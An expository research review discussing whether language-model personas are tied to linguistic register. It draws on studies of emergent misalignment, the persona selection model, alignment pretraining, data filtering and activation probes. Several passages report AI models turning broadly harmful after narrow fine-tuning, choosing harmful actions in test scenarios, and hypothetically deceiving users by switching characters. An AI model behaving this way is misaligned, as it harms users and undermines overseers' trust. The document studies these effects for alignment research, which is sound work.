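Later work extended the pattern from truth to safety. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model trained only to be helpful on safety examples about harassment and illegal activity. The model also became safer in categories removed from the training data. They repeated this with examples written from different ethical outlooks, and a model trained on consequentialist examples came to agree more with consequentialist statements than with duty-based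 ones. Some outlooks generalized to new situations much better than others, which the mixture account allows but does not explain.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the best-known current version of these ideas in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay published by the AI company Anthropic, though they stress that the ideas are not new. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional figures and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves.

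Fine-tuning data count as evidence about the Assistant's character. Training a model on an answer to a request should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. An assistant that adds a security hole to someone's code without being asked is probably not both competent and well-meaning. It may be malicious or sarcastic, and such characters also do harm elsewhere. Training on such code may therefore make the Assistant harmful in other situations, which is one explanation of emergent misalignment.

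It also explains the result of the security-course control, since a model that writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Researchers now deliberately reword training requests so that they ask for the unwanted behavior, a technique called inoculation prompting. Marks and colleagues illustrate it with the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

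In another of their examples, a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and stated that the United States has 38 states. A few old words, with no mention of a date, were enough to shift its assumptions about history and politics. Strictly, the old names belong to a historical variety of English and not a register, because they are tied to a period rather than a situation. But the example shows that vocabulary can serve as evidence for a whole set of other traits.

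This view also helps explain some odd chatbot behaviors that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. When the researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about a secret goal, the model continued by describing the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about dangerous AI.

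The essay treats characters as the source of personas and hardly mentions registers, but one of its observations is more about the type of document than the type of speaker. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that normally marks a user's message. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued with the closing lines of a programming notebook file, as if the request were part of that file. There is no character to select here, and the model seems to have inferred a genre first. The Assistant appears only when the document looks like a chat. In the equation, z therefore has to include the type of document as well as the speaker.

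### What post-training does besides selecting

Fine-tuning can't quite be Bayesian updating with each example as a piece of evidence. Suppose a malicious adviser is only 1% more likely than a careful one to produce each of 6,000 bad answers. The odds of malice would then grow by a factor of 1.01^6000, or roughly 10^26, and an ideal reasoner would be certain of malice. But fine-tuned models mostly still give acceptable answers, with misalignment rates of about 20 to 35% in the experiments described earlier. Perhaps the character they adopt is only sometimes harmful, or fine-tuning changes the weights much less than the evidence would justify.

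Marks and colleagues also consider the literal version too strong, and report evidence against it from an experiment in which the Assistant's preferences affected text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. They wrote an unfinished message in which a user tosses a coin to decide between a harmless puzzle about dice and a program for poisoning a city's water, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model chose the outcome that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

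Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack, such as ones related to refusing requests or to questions about the model's emotions. In one study that the essay cites, these made up less than 1% of the features. This small share supports the persona selection model, but Marks and colleagues warn that features learned in pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would overestimate their share.

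Post-training might also teach a model when to switch between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge extends to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to play Bob whenever the subject comes up, in which case the system as a whole would deceive the user even though neither character lies.

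Harmful fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, asked four large models to answer 30 questions about morality as each of 100 different people, ten times per question. They compared the original models with versions fine-tuned on either insecure or secure code. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. A measure of how consistently the models repeated their own answers fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of this loss comes from fine-tuning itself rather than the insecure code.

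Fine-tuning seems to have done more than give the Assistant a worse character, since it also disrupted the other hundred characters. One villain does not seem to have taken over every role, because that should have made the characters' answers more similar, and their averages moved further apart. A loss of general ability does not seem to explain the disruption either, since scores on a broad knowledge test showed no detectable drop. In one of the models, Qwen3-235B, Costa and Vicente also found that activations for 1,000 different characters varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code, especially in the last layers. For the mixture account, this means that fine-tuning can change how each source writes, p(w | z, c), as well as the weights of the sources.

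*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new character will be, or whether that character accounts for everything the language model does. The theory is also rather easy to fit to results after the fact. Careless programmers, not malicious ones, write most of the insecure code on the web, so one might have expected training on insecure code to produce a careless Assistant. The usual reply is that the flaws in the training examples look deliberate. That is plausible, but the theory needs an independent estimate, made before the experiment, of which traits occur together in the corpus. Register counts could supply part of that estimate.

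### Training on one register at a time

If models learn personas from kinds of text, changing the mixture of texts should change the model. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) describe their study as the first to select pretraining data by register. They took English web pages from the HPLT collection, which already has register labels, and trained a separate model on each of 19 datasets. Twelve contained a single register, a subregister or a hybrid, five were combinations, and two were general web collections for comparison. Every model had 1.71 billion parameters and processed 100 billion tokens.

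The researchers tested the models on nine standard benchmarks covering science questions, common sense, social situations and general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy at the end of training for most of the datasets.

| Training data | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mix of instructions, description, opinion and the instruction–information hybrid | 47.5 |
| The same mix without opinion | 46.6 |
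| FineWeb, a filtered web collection | 46.6 |
| Hybrid of instructions and information | 46.5 |
| HPLT with all registers | 45.7 |
| Description of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion, such as advertising | 39.3 |
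| Lyrical | 35.8 |

Almost every register did worse on its own than the full mixture. The researchers were surprised that opinion, which includes reviews and blogs, did well and that news did poorly. With only one model per dataset, differences of a point or less are weak evidence, but the range from 36 to 47% is far too wide to be chance.

The averages hide differences between tasks. Training on instructions produced one of the best models for reasoning about physical objects and one of the worst for general knowledge. Training on narrative produced a model that was good at questions about social situations and bad at difficult science questions. These results would be expected if a model learns the information in its training text. But register and topic change together in this design, which makes their effects hard to separate. Recipes, for example, differ from novels in grammar and also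 contain much more information about how food changes when it is cooked.

All nine benchmarks measure capability. Myntti and colleagues did not test for harmful behaviour or turn the models into assistants, so the study provides no evidence on whether any register makes a model less safe. To find out, one could give all 19 models the same post-training and the same bad medical advice, then compare their misalignment rates. This would not be very hard, although models of this size might be too weak to give coherent answers.

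### Adding and removing documents about AI

Experiments that did measure safety changed the content of the pretraining data instead. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves badly because it was trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human minds, about 9% of the pretraining data. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult decision and chooses either the safe or the harmful action.

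Each test question described a situation, identified the model as an AI assistant, and offered two actions. Some questions came from articles and had matching artificial documents in the training data, while those from textbooks had none. The figures are the percentages of harmful choices before post-training.

| Material about AI in the training data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
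|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45 | 40 |
| Removed | 31 | 22 |
| Harmful examples added | 51 | 40 |
| Good examples added | 9 | 6 |

The good examples had a large effect, which carried over to questions for which the model had no matching documents. The harmful examples had much less effect. Each question had only two options, so a model choosing at random would pick the harmful one 50% of the time, and even the worst model showed no real preference for harm. Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose harmful actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unchanged model. Oddly, the model with harmful examples also ended up better than the unchanged one.

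This fits the mixture account well because the documents change what the corpus implies about AI systems, and the model behaves accordingly when told that it is one. But the change was in content, not register. The researchers generated both the good and the harmful examples as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and plot summaries, and varied the AI's decision and the reasons for it. If the mix of forms was about the same in both sets, as seems likely, register cannot explain the difference between 9% and 51%. The filtered model is harder to interpret because removing everything about AI probably also removed a disproportionate amount of technology news and science fiction, and the researchers replaced what they removed with random documents from the rest of the corpus.

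Tice and colleagues also tried to use good examples to protect models against emergent misalignment, but it didn't work. Apparently, later fine-tuning can still select a worse character even when the Assistant starts out better.

The unchanged model in that study came from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which removed documents related to biological weapons from pretraining to see whether this would keep a model from learning about them. A list of keywords flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents, and in one version a classifier then picked out the dangerous ones among the flagged documents from the last phase of training. The filtered models did much worse than the unchanged one on questions about dangerous biology and about as well on everything else. They also learned little about these subjects during 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million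 tokens from a separate collection of texts about them.

This filter selected documents by topic. In the version that used a classifier, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with harmless ones that contained the same keywords, to keep the share of scientific text similar. This comes close to changing content while holding register fixed, although they did not measure register.

They contrast their result with earlier studies in which filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to trick. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with crimes. This fits the mixture account, because a model can piece together a villain from thousands of novels, reviews and forum posts, and removing the worst of them leaves plenty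 of material. The drop from 45% to 31% in Tice and colleagues' experiment suggests that filtering can affect tendencies to some degree, at least when it removes nearly everything about one kind of character. Adding good examples still worked much better than filtering.

None of these experiments separates the character from the kind of text in which it appears. The documents of Tice and colleagues describe similar decisions in several forms, so a follow-up experiment could train one model only on the science fiction and another only on the research papers, with the same decisions and the same number of tokens in each. If the two models behaved alike, their behaviour would depend on the content of the decisions rather than the kind of text. If the fiction changed behaviour mainly in stories and the papers mainly in technical discussion, each model would have learned how AI systems act in a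 given kind of text, and its character would be tied to register.

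## Is a persona anything more than a register?

Whether a model's character can be tied to a register depends partly on what counts as a character. In *Concrete Research Ideas on AI Personas*, Warncke, Riché and Tan (2026) ask for a mathematical framing of personas that would yield testable predictions about language models. When their list was posted on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested defining personas as the distinct contexts that generate the training text, where a context is distinct if knowing it makes the text easier to predict. "Wikipedia article" and "academic paper" would then both be personas. This definition covers much more than the simulated characters described by Marks and colleagues.

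Under this proposal, a persona is the same thing as the source z in the mixture account. Every register then counts as a persona, because knowing the register helps with prediction. A persona need not be a register, however, since two forum users who write in the same register can still be distinct contexts.

Another participant liked the proposal as a working definition but warned that the variables that define where a document came from need not be the attributes that shape a model's goals, beliefs and values. The reader who had made the proposal then narrowed it to contexts that resemble people or agents, and to the properties of those contexts that we would include in the persona of a human or a fictional character. The narrower definition excludes an automated weather station, but the editors of a Wikipedia page, taken together, could still be a persona.

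The narrower definition is better, but it no longer equates personas with registers, because it requires knowing which properties belong to a character, and the idea of a context doesn't specify them. The same reader also argued that training approximates Bayesian learning, with contexts as input and attributes as output. Even if that is right, a model can learn only the attributes that its texts reveal, so how much a register reveals about anyone's values depends on the texts.

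### The same person, the same register

A persona is not the same thing as a register, because each can change without the other. A doctor might write on a clinic leaflet, "Anyone with a nosebleed should leave the sauna," and in a message to a brother, "get out of there you idiot, you're dripping on the bench". The register differs, but the medical knowledge and the concern for the reader are the same. If the leaflet said "enter" instead of "leave", it would have the same number of words and letters, the same modal verb and the same values on all of Biber's 67 markers, but it would no longer show that knowledge and concern.

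The altered leaflet is an artificial example, but dishonest advice often works this way. A fraudulent financial adviser has good reason to write like an honest one, because a client who noticed the difference would leave.

The two advisers have different purposes, but this does not put them in different registers. Purpose helps to define a register, but linguists explain registers by recognised purposes, such as giving advice. In the security-course control, the request stated the purpose openly. A purpose that a writer hides successfully does not affect the markers, and counting it as a separate register would make the claim that personas are registers impossible to check.

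Linguists have measured how much a person's writing changes with the situation. *Register versus idiolect variation* reports a Czech experiment in which 200 people each wrote letters for the same four scenarios. The researchers placed the letters on a set of register dimensions for Czech. Letters by the same person were on average 1.46 units apart, while letters for the same scenario were only 1.10 apart. Of the variation that scenario and author explained together, the scenario accounted for 61 to 73%, depending on the statistical method, and the author for the remaining 27 to 39%. These figures describe variation in grammar, and the letters could not show whether a person's values also stayed the same.

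Grieve (2023), in *Register variation explains stylometric authorship analysis*, argues that even these personal differences are a matter of register. Programs can identify an author by how often the author uses words such as "the" and "of", but there is no accepted explanation of why this works. Many analysts explain it by individual dialects, but studies of dialect compare different ways of saying the same thing, such as "trunk" and "boot", and "the" has no such alternative. Grieve proposes instead that authors write in subtly different registers even when their situations are the same.

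To test this, Grieve collected 130 opinion articles by each of two writers, William Hague and Charles Moore, who are of similar age and background and wrote for the same newspaper. Grieve analysed the articles once with the methods of authorship research and once with multidimensional analysis. Both analyses clearly separated the two writers and showed nearly identical patterns of variation.

Gracheva (2023) offers some support, finding that fine distinctions in what texts were meant to communicate predicted how they vary within a register, whereas age and gender did not. If Grieve's result holds for authors in general, an individual voice is a very narrow register, and a language model might represent voices and registers in the same way. But Hague and Moore both wrote as conservatives, so the differences between them probably had little to do with their values. Comparing two columnists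 who write alike but disagree on most issues would be more informative.

### Three theories and what they predict

Michael Halliday separated dialect, which depends on who the speaker is, from register, which depends on what the speaker is doing. He described a situation by its field (the activity and its subject), its tenor (the relationship between the people involved) and its mode (the part language plays, including whether it is spoken or written). A leaflet's field might be advice about nosebleeds, its tenor that of an expert addressing strangers, and its mode writing that allows no reply.

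Tenor comes closest to a persona. It covers roles such as doctor and patient, and Halliday linked it to choices such as commands, modal verbs and evaluative words. But a role is not a character, since a careful doctor and a quack both have the role of doctor. If a text predictor divides register as Halliday did, it should track field, tenor and mode more or less separately. A feature for an expert addressing a layperson would then be active in advice about both medicine and cars, and it would not distinguish good advice from bad.

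For Asif Agha, a register always involves types of people. In *Enregisterment and Communication in Social History* (2015), he uses "enregisterment" for the process by which people come to treat a group of behaviours as the sign of a kind of person. Schoolchildren in Copenhagen, for example, distinguish "integrated" from "street" speech. Standard word order and polite phrases suggest wealth, academic skill and self-possession, while swearing and words from languages such as Turkish or Arabic suggest toughness. The children say "integrated" speech is right for teachers and "street" speech for friends. In a Danish comedy show, a student called Latifah discusses nuclear physics in fluent "integrated" speech, then switches to "street" when she answers the phone.

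A text predictor should learn such stereotypes, because its training text includes novels, comedies and complaints about how people talk, as well as records of their actual speech. Slang in a prompt should then make tough behaviour more likely in the continuation, even if the people who use that slang are no tougher than anyone else. Similarly, if fiction gives its villains a recognisable way of talking, a prompt written that way should make cruelty more likely. But the joke in the sketch depends on Latifah being one character with two registers. To continue it well, a model would have to represent her separately from both.

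Penelope Eckert studied how teenagers use such signs in high schools near Detroit, where the "jocks" built their social lives around school and the "burnouts" rejected it. *Three Waves of Variation Study* (Eckert, 2012) recounts that the burnouts used more non-standard forms, and that one group of girls, who prided themselves on being the wildest burnouts, used the most. Eckert concluded that the forms signal characteristics rather than membership of a category, and that their meaning is vague until they combine in a style.

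*The limits of meaning* (Eckert, 2019) cites an experiment by Kathryn Campbell-Kibler on pronunciations such as "walkin'" and "walking". Listeners heard "walkin'" as condescending when they took the speaker for an educated northerner, and "walking" as trying too hard when they took the speaker for a southerner.

If Eckert is right, a good predictor has to interpret markers in combination. A dimension score gives each marker the same sign whatever else the text contains, so a persona feature could depend on the same markers linguists count and still correlate only weakly with the scores.

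Eckert uses "persona" for the kind of person someone claims to be in a given situation, without assuming a stable self behind it. A persona in this sense is close to a register, because both change with the situation. Researchers who study misaligned models use the word more strictly and worry about harmful traits that persist when the situation changes.

### Stance and safety

Eckert also cites Scott Kiesling's view that a style is an accumulation of stances. This view is useful for safety because a single answer can take a stance, while a persona becomes apparent only over many answers.

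John Du Bois introduced the stance triangle, an influential model of stance, in a 2007 chapter of *Stancetaking in Discourse*. The triangle's corners are the speaker, the other person and the thing they are talking about. *Taking a stance on emotion* (Du Bois and Kärkkäinen, 2012) describes stance as a single act with three aspects. A speaker evaluates something, thereby takes a position, and thereby aligns with the other person to a greater or lesser degree.

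Suppose a user writes that the sauna is worth a few nosebleeds, and a chatbot replies, "Exactly, doctors fuss too much." The chatbot evaluates the nosebleeds as trivial, positions itself as someone who knows better than doctors, and aligns itself with the user. The evaluation makes this stance unsafe, and the alignment probably makes it more persuasive. A chatbot that took similar stances on car brakes and savings would begin to look like a consistent character. Register matters here because many registers have typical stances, such as condemnation in a scathing review or praise in an advertisement.

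Biber and Finegan (1989), in *Styles of stance in English*, set out to measure stance by counting twelve categories of marker in 500 texts, mostly from the same collections of British English as Biber's 1988 study. Six of the categories were adverbs, verbs and adjectives of certainty and of doubt. The others were markers of emotion, hedges, emphatics, and modal verbs of possibility, necessity and prediction.

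They then used cluster analysis, which groups similar texts rather than markers, and found six stance styles, including "Emphatic Expression of Affect" and "Expository Expression of Doubt". Texts in the "Faceless" style have few stance markers of any kind, and about three-quarters of the academic texts were in that group.

Stance counts depend on register, so comparisons of stance are meaningful only within a register. Biber (2004), in *Historical patterns for the grammatical marking of stance*, reports that stance markers are more common in conversation than in news or academic prose. Speakers in conversation rely heavily on "think", "know" and "say" followed by a clause, while news writers prefer constructions such as "likely to". A dataset of chatty answers would therefore appear to contain more stance than a dataset of formal ones, even if both gave the same advice with the same confidence.

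### What can be counted

Here are three invented replies to someone who wants to go back into the sauna with a nosebleed.

- Careful: "You should maybe skip the sauna this week. It is certainly sensible to see a doctor, who might find the cause."
- Reckless: "You should maybe skip the doctor this week. It is certainly sensible to use the sauna, which might clear your nose."
- Sarcastic: "Brilliant plan. Nothing helps a nosebleed like more heat."

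| | Careful | Reckless | Sarcastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges ("maybe") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certainty adverbs ("certainly") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Evaluative adjectives ("sensible", "brilliant") | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Necessity modals ("should") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Possibility modals ("might") | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Literal recommendation | see a doctor | use the sauna | use the sauna |
| Intended recommendation | see a doctor | use the sauna | stay out |
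| Does the writer endorse harm? | no | yes | no |

A program can fill in the first five rows from word lists, and it would give the careful and reckless replies identical scores. Filling in the last three rows requires understanding what "sensible" and "brilliant" refer to, whether the writer means them, and what heat does to a bleeding nose. In an earlier study of adverbs alone, Biber and Finegan found that the markers' functions often differ considerably from their literal meanings. For example, "surely" literally expresses certainty, but people often use it when they expect disagreement.

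Counts are more useful for measuring confidence. In OpenAI's sauna example, the correct answer contained more hedges than the obviously wrong one. If bad advice is usually more confident than good advice, a count of hedges and certainty markers will separate the two on average. The count can't show whether the confidence is justified, because that depends on the facts, and it would miss bad advice written in a suitably cautious tone.

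### What register could carry

A register could plausibly convey a persona's role, its distance from the reader and how confident it usually is. Through stereotypes, it could also convey expectations about how such a person behaves. It could not by itself determine what the persona endorses, whether it is sincere, or whether it would keep the same values in a letter and a joke. A model may still use register as evidence about these questions, as in the "Oh, brilliant" example. This evidence is least reliable when writers have a reason to disguise their intentions.

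In emergent misalignment, a model that learns bad advice about cars goes on to give harmful answers about money and politics. This does not settle whether a persona is more than a register, because in Halliday's terms mainly the field, or subject matter, changes. Most of the test questions call for the same kind of text as the training data, a written answer from an assistant to a user, so tenor and mode stay roughly the same. The harmful character could still be tied to that kind of text. A stricter test would also ask the misaligned model for a clinic leaflet and a wedding speech, and check whether the same values appear in both.

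## Do models represent register and genre internally?

A model can tie a character to a kind of text only if its activations carry information about the kind of text. The weak form of the claim is that activations carry this information, and researchers usually look for it with a probe.

### What a probe can show

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts some property of the text. To build one for news reports, researchers run labelled pages through the model and record an activation vector h for each page at one layer. The model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe then computes

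p(news | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probability is high for news and low for other pages. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on pages that they kept out of its training.

A high probe score shows only that a simple formula can extract the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, warns that a probe may detect something that only correlates with the property, as word frequency does with part of speech. The model's later layers may also never use the property. A powerful enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise.

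*Excess Separability* (2026) describes and extends a check for this last problem that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels. If it learns these almost as well as the real ones, its accuracy comes from the probe itself rather than from the model. *Excess Separability* also calls for comparing the probe with the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts. Low scores are hard to interpret too, since the information may be in another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

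Researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the features that both a probe and the model's decision relied on from those that only the probe relied on. Removing the shared features flipped the model's output much more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features. Many of the features a probe relies on therefore seem to carry information that the model doesn't use in its decision.

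*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) also points out that a probe can succeed even when the property it reads accounts for a very small share of the variation in the activations. If register were such a property, the weak form would be true but of little use for explaining personas.

### Topic in disguise

Suppose the news pages in a collection are mostly about politics and the instructions are mostly about cooking. A probe that responds to "minister" and "flour" will accurately classify other pages from that collection without detecting register.

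In *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023), Roussinov and Sharoff devised a test of how far a genre classifier depends on familiar subject matter. They train a classifier on documents that lack some topic, such as medicine, test it on documents where that topic is prominent, and compare its performance with that of a classifier whose training data covered the topic. A larger gap between the two means greater dependence. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) applies the same test to large language models and tries to narrow the gap with prompts that tell the model to consider style and purpose and ignore the topic.

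Probes can do much worse on a corpus they weren't trained on. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from seven models' activations on their essays, which came from nine corpora in seven languages. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human ratings, the probes averaged 0.587 on new essays from the same corpora. On a corpus left out of training, they averaged 0.379, only 0.043 better than a baseline that used just the length of the essay, its sentences and its words. The probes had apparently learned what was typical of each corpus, including its topics and its raters' habits. Proficiency is similar to register in that both are matters of degree and hard to separate from topic.

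Memorisation is a further risk. *Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) found that language models can identify the author and genre of short passages from novels, but that model families seem to differ in how much they rely on style and how much on having memorised the source. Web pages in a public corpus may also have been in a model's pretraining data.

### Web registers in Mistral-7B

Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a model represents register, in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*. They passed texts through Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and averaged the activations over each text. They then trained a range of standard classifiers to predict the kind of text from the averages at each layer, using 80% of the texts for training and the rest for testing. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores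 of all the categories, so that a rare category counts as much as a common one.

The researchers wrote 669 prompts for one dataset and had the chat version of Mistral-7B answer them. GPT-4 then cut the answers into chunks and labelled each as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code, and people removed the mislabelled ones. The best probe reached a macro F1 of 0.98. The other dataset was CORE, the hand-labelled collection of web pages. They merged its fine categories into eight: news reports, informational pages, opinion, sports reports, personal blogs, persuasion, discussion and instructions. The best score on this dataset was 0.71.

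The lower figure, 0.71 on the CORE pages, is more important. A close relative of the probed model wrote the synthetic texts from prompts meant to produce particular types, so they are probably more stereotyped than human writing. Most code can also be identified by punctuation alone. The CORE pages were written by people and sorted into categories devised by linguists, which overlap as registers do. The human raters disagreed often enough that a score near 1 is unrealistic, and even the BERT classifier built for this task reached only 68%. That result and the 0.71 are not strictly comparable, because the category sets may differ, but 0.71 is good for a simple classifier on top of an unmodified model.

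As a control, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues trained the same probes on a copy of Mistral-7B with random weights. These probes did worse on both datasets, which the researchers take to mean that the real probes don't rely on spurious correlations. That conclusion is too strong, because a network with random weights still turns each word into its own fixed vector, so the average over a page depends on which words the page contains. The control therefore shows roughly how well a probe can do from a page's words without their order. Pretraining makes register easier to detect, but it does the same for topic, and one of the eight categories is sports reports. No off-topic test exists for this probe, so an unknown part of the 0.71 is due to topic.

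A better dataset would express the same content in several registers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) uses medical facts written in the style of a textbook, a patient's forum post, a doctor's abbreviated notes and an internet comment. It tests whether a probe for correct answers, trained only on the textbook versions, still works on the others. One could instead train a probe to recognise the register using some of the facts, then test it on the rest. Because every fact would appear in every register, the probe could not rely on topic.

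Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also found that probes were more accurate in deeper layers. This may not hold for other models. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell idioms such as "bite the bullet" from plain sentences in two models with a billion parameters each. In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy was highest in the last few layers, at 97.5%. In Gemma-3-1B, it was highest at the input, at 85%, and fell to about chance by the end. With only 40 sentences, the exact numbers mean little, but a probe that works at the input is mostly detecting vocabulary.

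### Slang in Gemma 2

Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, controlled for vocabulary more carefully. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences containing words with both a literal and a slang sense. In English, for example, "fire" appears in a sentence about a fire in London 300 years ago and in "That movie was straight fire." Because the word is the same, only the context distinguishes the two senses.

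They ran the sentences through Gemma-2-9B, Google's open model with 9 billion parameters, and used existing sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features for layers 9 and 20. They looked only at the activations on the ambiguous word itself. For each feature i, whose strength is f_i, they computed

Δ_i = P(f_i > 0 | slang) − P(f_i > 0 | literal)

or how much more often the feature is active when the word is slang. They then listed the 100 features with the highest Δ in each language. Nine features appeared in all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. To see how many would do so by chance, the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times and repeated the procedure. The average was 0.74 and the highest count was 7.

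The shared features are real, but they are a small minority. At each layer, the three lists together contained 250 different features, of which about 210 were on only one language's list and about 30 were on exactly two. Most of what the model represents about slang seems to be specific to a language. Even within the shared group, no single feature covers all slang. One feature at layer 20 had a precision of 97%, but it was active on only 24% of the slang tokens.

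The directions of the shared features also cluster loosely. Kialy and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between these directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. At layer 20, the average was 0.152, nearly eight times the typical size of the similarity between these features and random features. At layer 9, the ratio was about four. This is a clear statistical pattern, but a cosine of 0.152 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, so the directions are far from identical.

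The intervention is the most valuable part of the study. The researchers averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20 and added the result to the activations while the model completed openings such as "I think that…". GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. Stronger steering made the text less formal in all three languages. It also worked in German, Japanese, Hindi, Thai, Georgian and Amharic, which were not used to find the features. Across these six, average formality fell from 0.55 at the most formal setting to 0.25 at the most informal. Random features had no comparable effect. Steering towards formality turned "Yo, that party was…" into a polite remark about meeting interesting people.

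The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The automatic ratings correlated only moderately (0.62) with human ratings, which covered just four of the nine languages. About a tenth of the completions switched language, mostly to English, which suggests the shared features may be partly English.

It is also unclear how much of this is register. Slang is only one part of informal language, which also includes contractions, fragments and loose sentence structure. The slang senses also differ from the literal ones in more than formality. "Fire" and "sick" are both praise as slang, so a feature for enthusiasm could pass the same test. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that meaning, emotion and stance vary along with register in their data, and claim only that the features are strongly associated with register. But steering with features found on single slang words changed the tone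 of whole completions, which supports a broader reading.

### Hedged requests and signed names

In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) asked whether a model's answers depend on how a request is phrased. They took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version contained hedges, tag questions such as "isn't it?", words such as "we" and "our", and adjectives such as "lovely", all of which earlier research associates with women's language. The other was direct and used "I". In a sample of 60 rewritten requests, human raters judged that 57 still asked for the same thing.

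Four models received both versions. The requests with women-associated markers generally led to simpler vocabulary and more readable text, most consistently for emails and job applications. The answers were also less formal. These requests contained at least seven times as many politeness markers as the others, but the answers were no more polite, so the models weren't just copying the request.

The researchers then added "Sign off as" and a common male or female name to each request. The names had no measurable effect on the answers, while the style of the request had about the same effect as before.

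Probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller open model, showed a similar contrast. They could tell the two styles apart with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5, but men's names from women's with only 71.7%. The 98.8% is not very impressive, because GPT-4 had deliberately inserted the markers and a probe only has to detect words such as "maybe" and "we". Accuracy was already 96% after one layer. But it was at chance on the input embeddings, although an average of word embeddings should reveal those same words, so the layer-by-layer results are somewhat doubtful.

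Van Koevering and Field also replaced the activations for one version of a request with those for the other. Doing this in the first eight layers changed the model's predictions most. However, swapping a whole activation swaps everything that differs between the requests, so it can't show that style in particular caused the change. Steering along the probe's direction is better evidence. It produced more hedging, but only within a narrow range of strengths, beyond which the text became incoherent.

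The paper is inconsistent about how the model represents names and style. In one place it says they share a representational space, which would suggest that the model treats style as a sign of gender, and in another that they occupy largely separate subspaces. Both probes peak at layer 5, which supports neither view. The behavioural result doesn't depend on which view is right. Hedges, questions and first-person pronouns are all markers of Biber's involved dimension, so the experiment makes a small change of register with the task held fixed, and that change had more influence than an explicit label. However, a name for the sign-off is a weak label, and a model may treat it simply as text to put at the bottom of the letter.

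### Probing for Biber's dimensions

No published study appears to have probed a language model for Biber's dimension scores. Researchers have computed the scores for text that models write, for example in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), without examining the models' activations.

The closest precedent is *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model* (2020), which trained linear probes to predict the values of 68 linguistic markers from BERT's representation of a sentence. Like Biber's list, these markers cover parts of speech, verb forms and sentence structure, though the two lists differ. BERT's representations beat a simple baseline for every group of markers. Jing and Yao (2025), in *Sparse Auto-Encoder Interprets Linguistic Features in Large Language Models*, compared minimally different sentences to find features for individual linguistic phenomena, from sounds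 to pragmatics. They then changed the strength of these features to test whether the features control the phenomena.

If a model's activations reveal the markers, they also reveal the dimension scores, for a purely arithmetical reason. Suppose a linear probe predicts the standardised rate of marker j as w_j·h + b_j. A dimension score adds some of these rates and subtracts others, so with s_j = 1 or −1 for each marker on the dimension,

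score ≈ Σ_j s_j (w_j·h + b_j) = (Σ_j s_j w_j)·h + Σ_j s_j b_j

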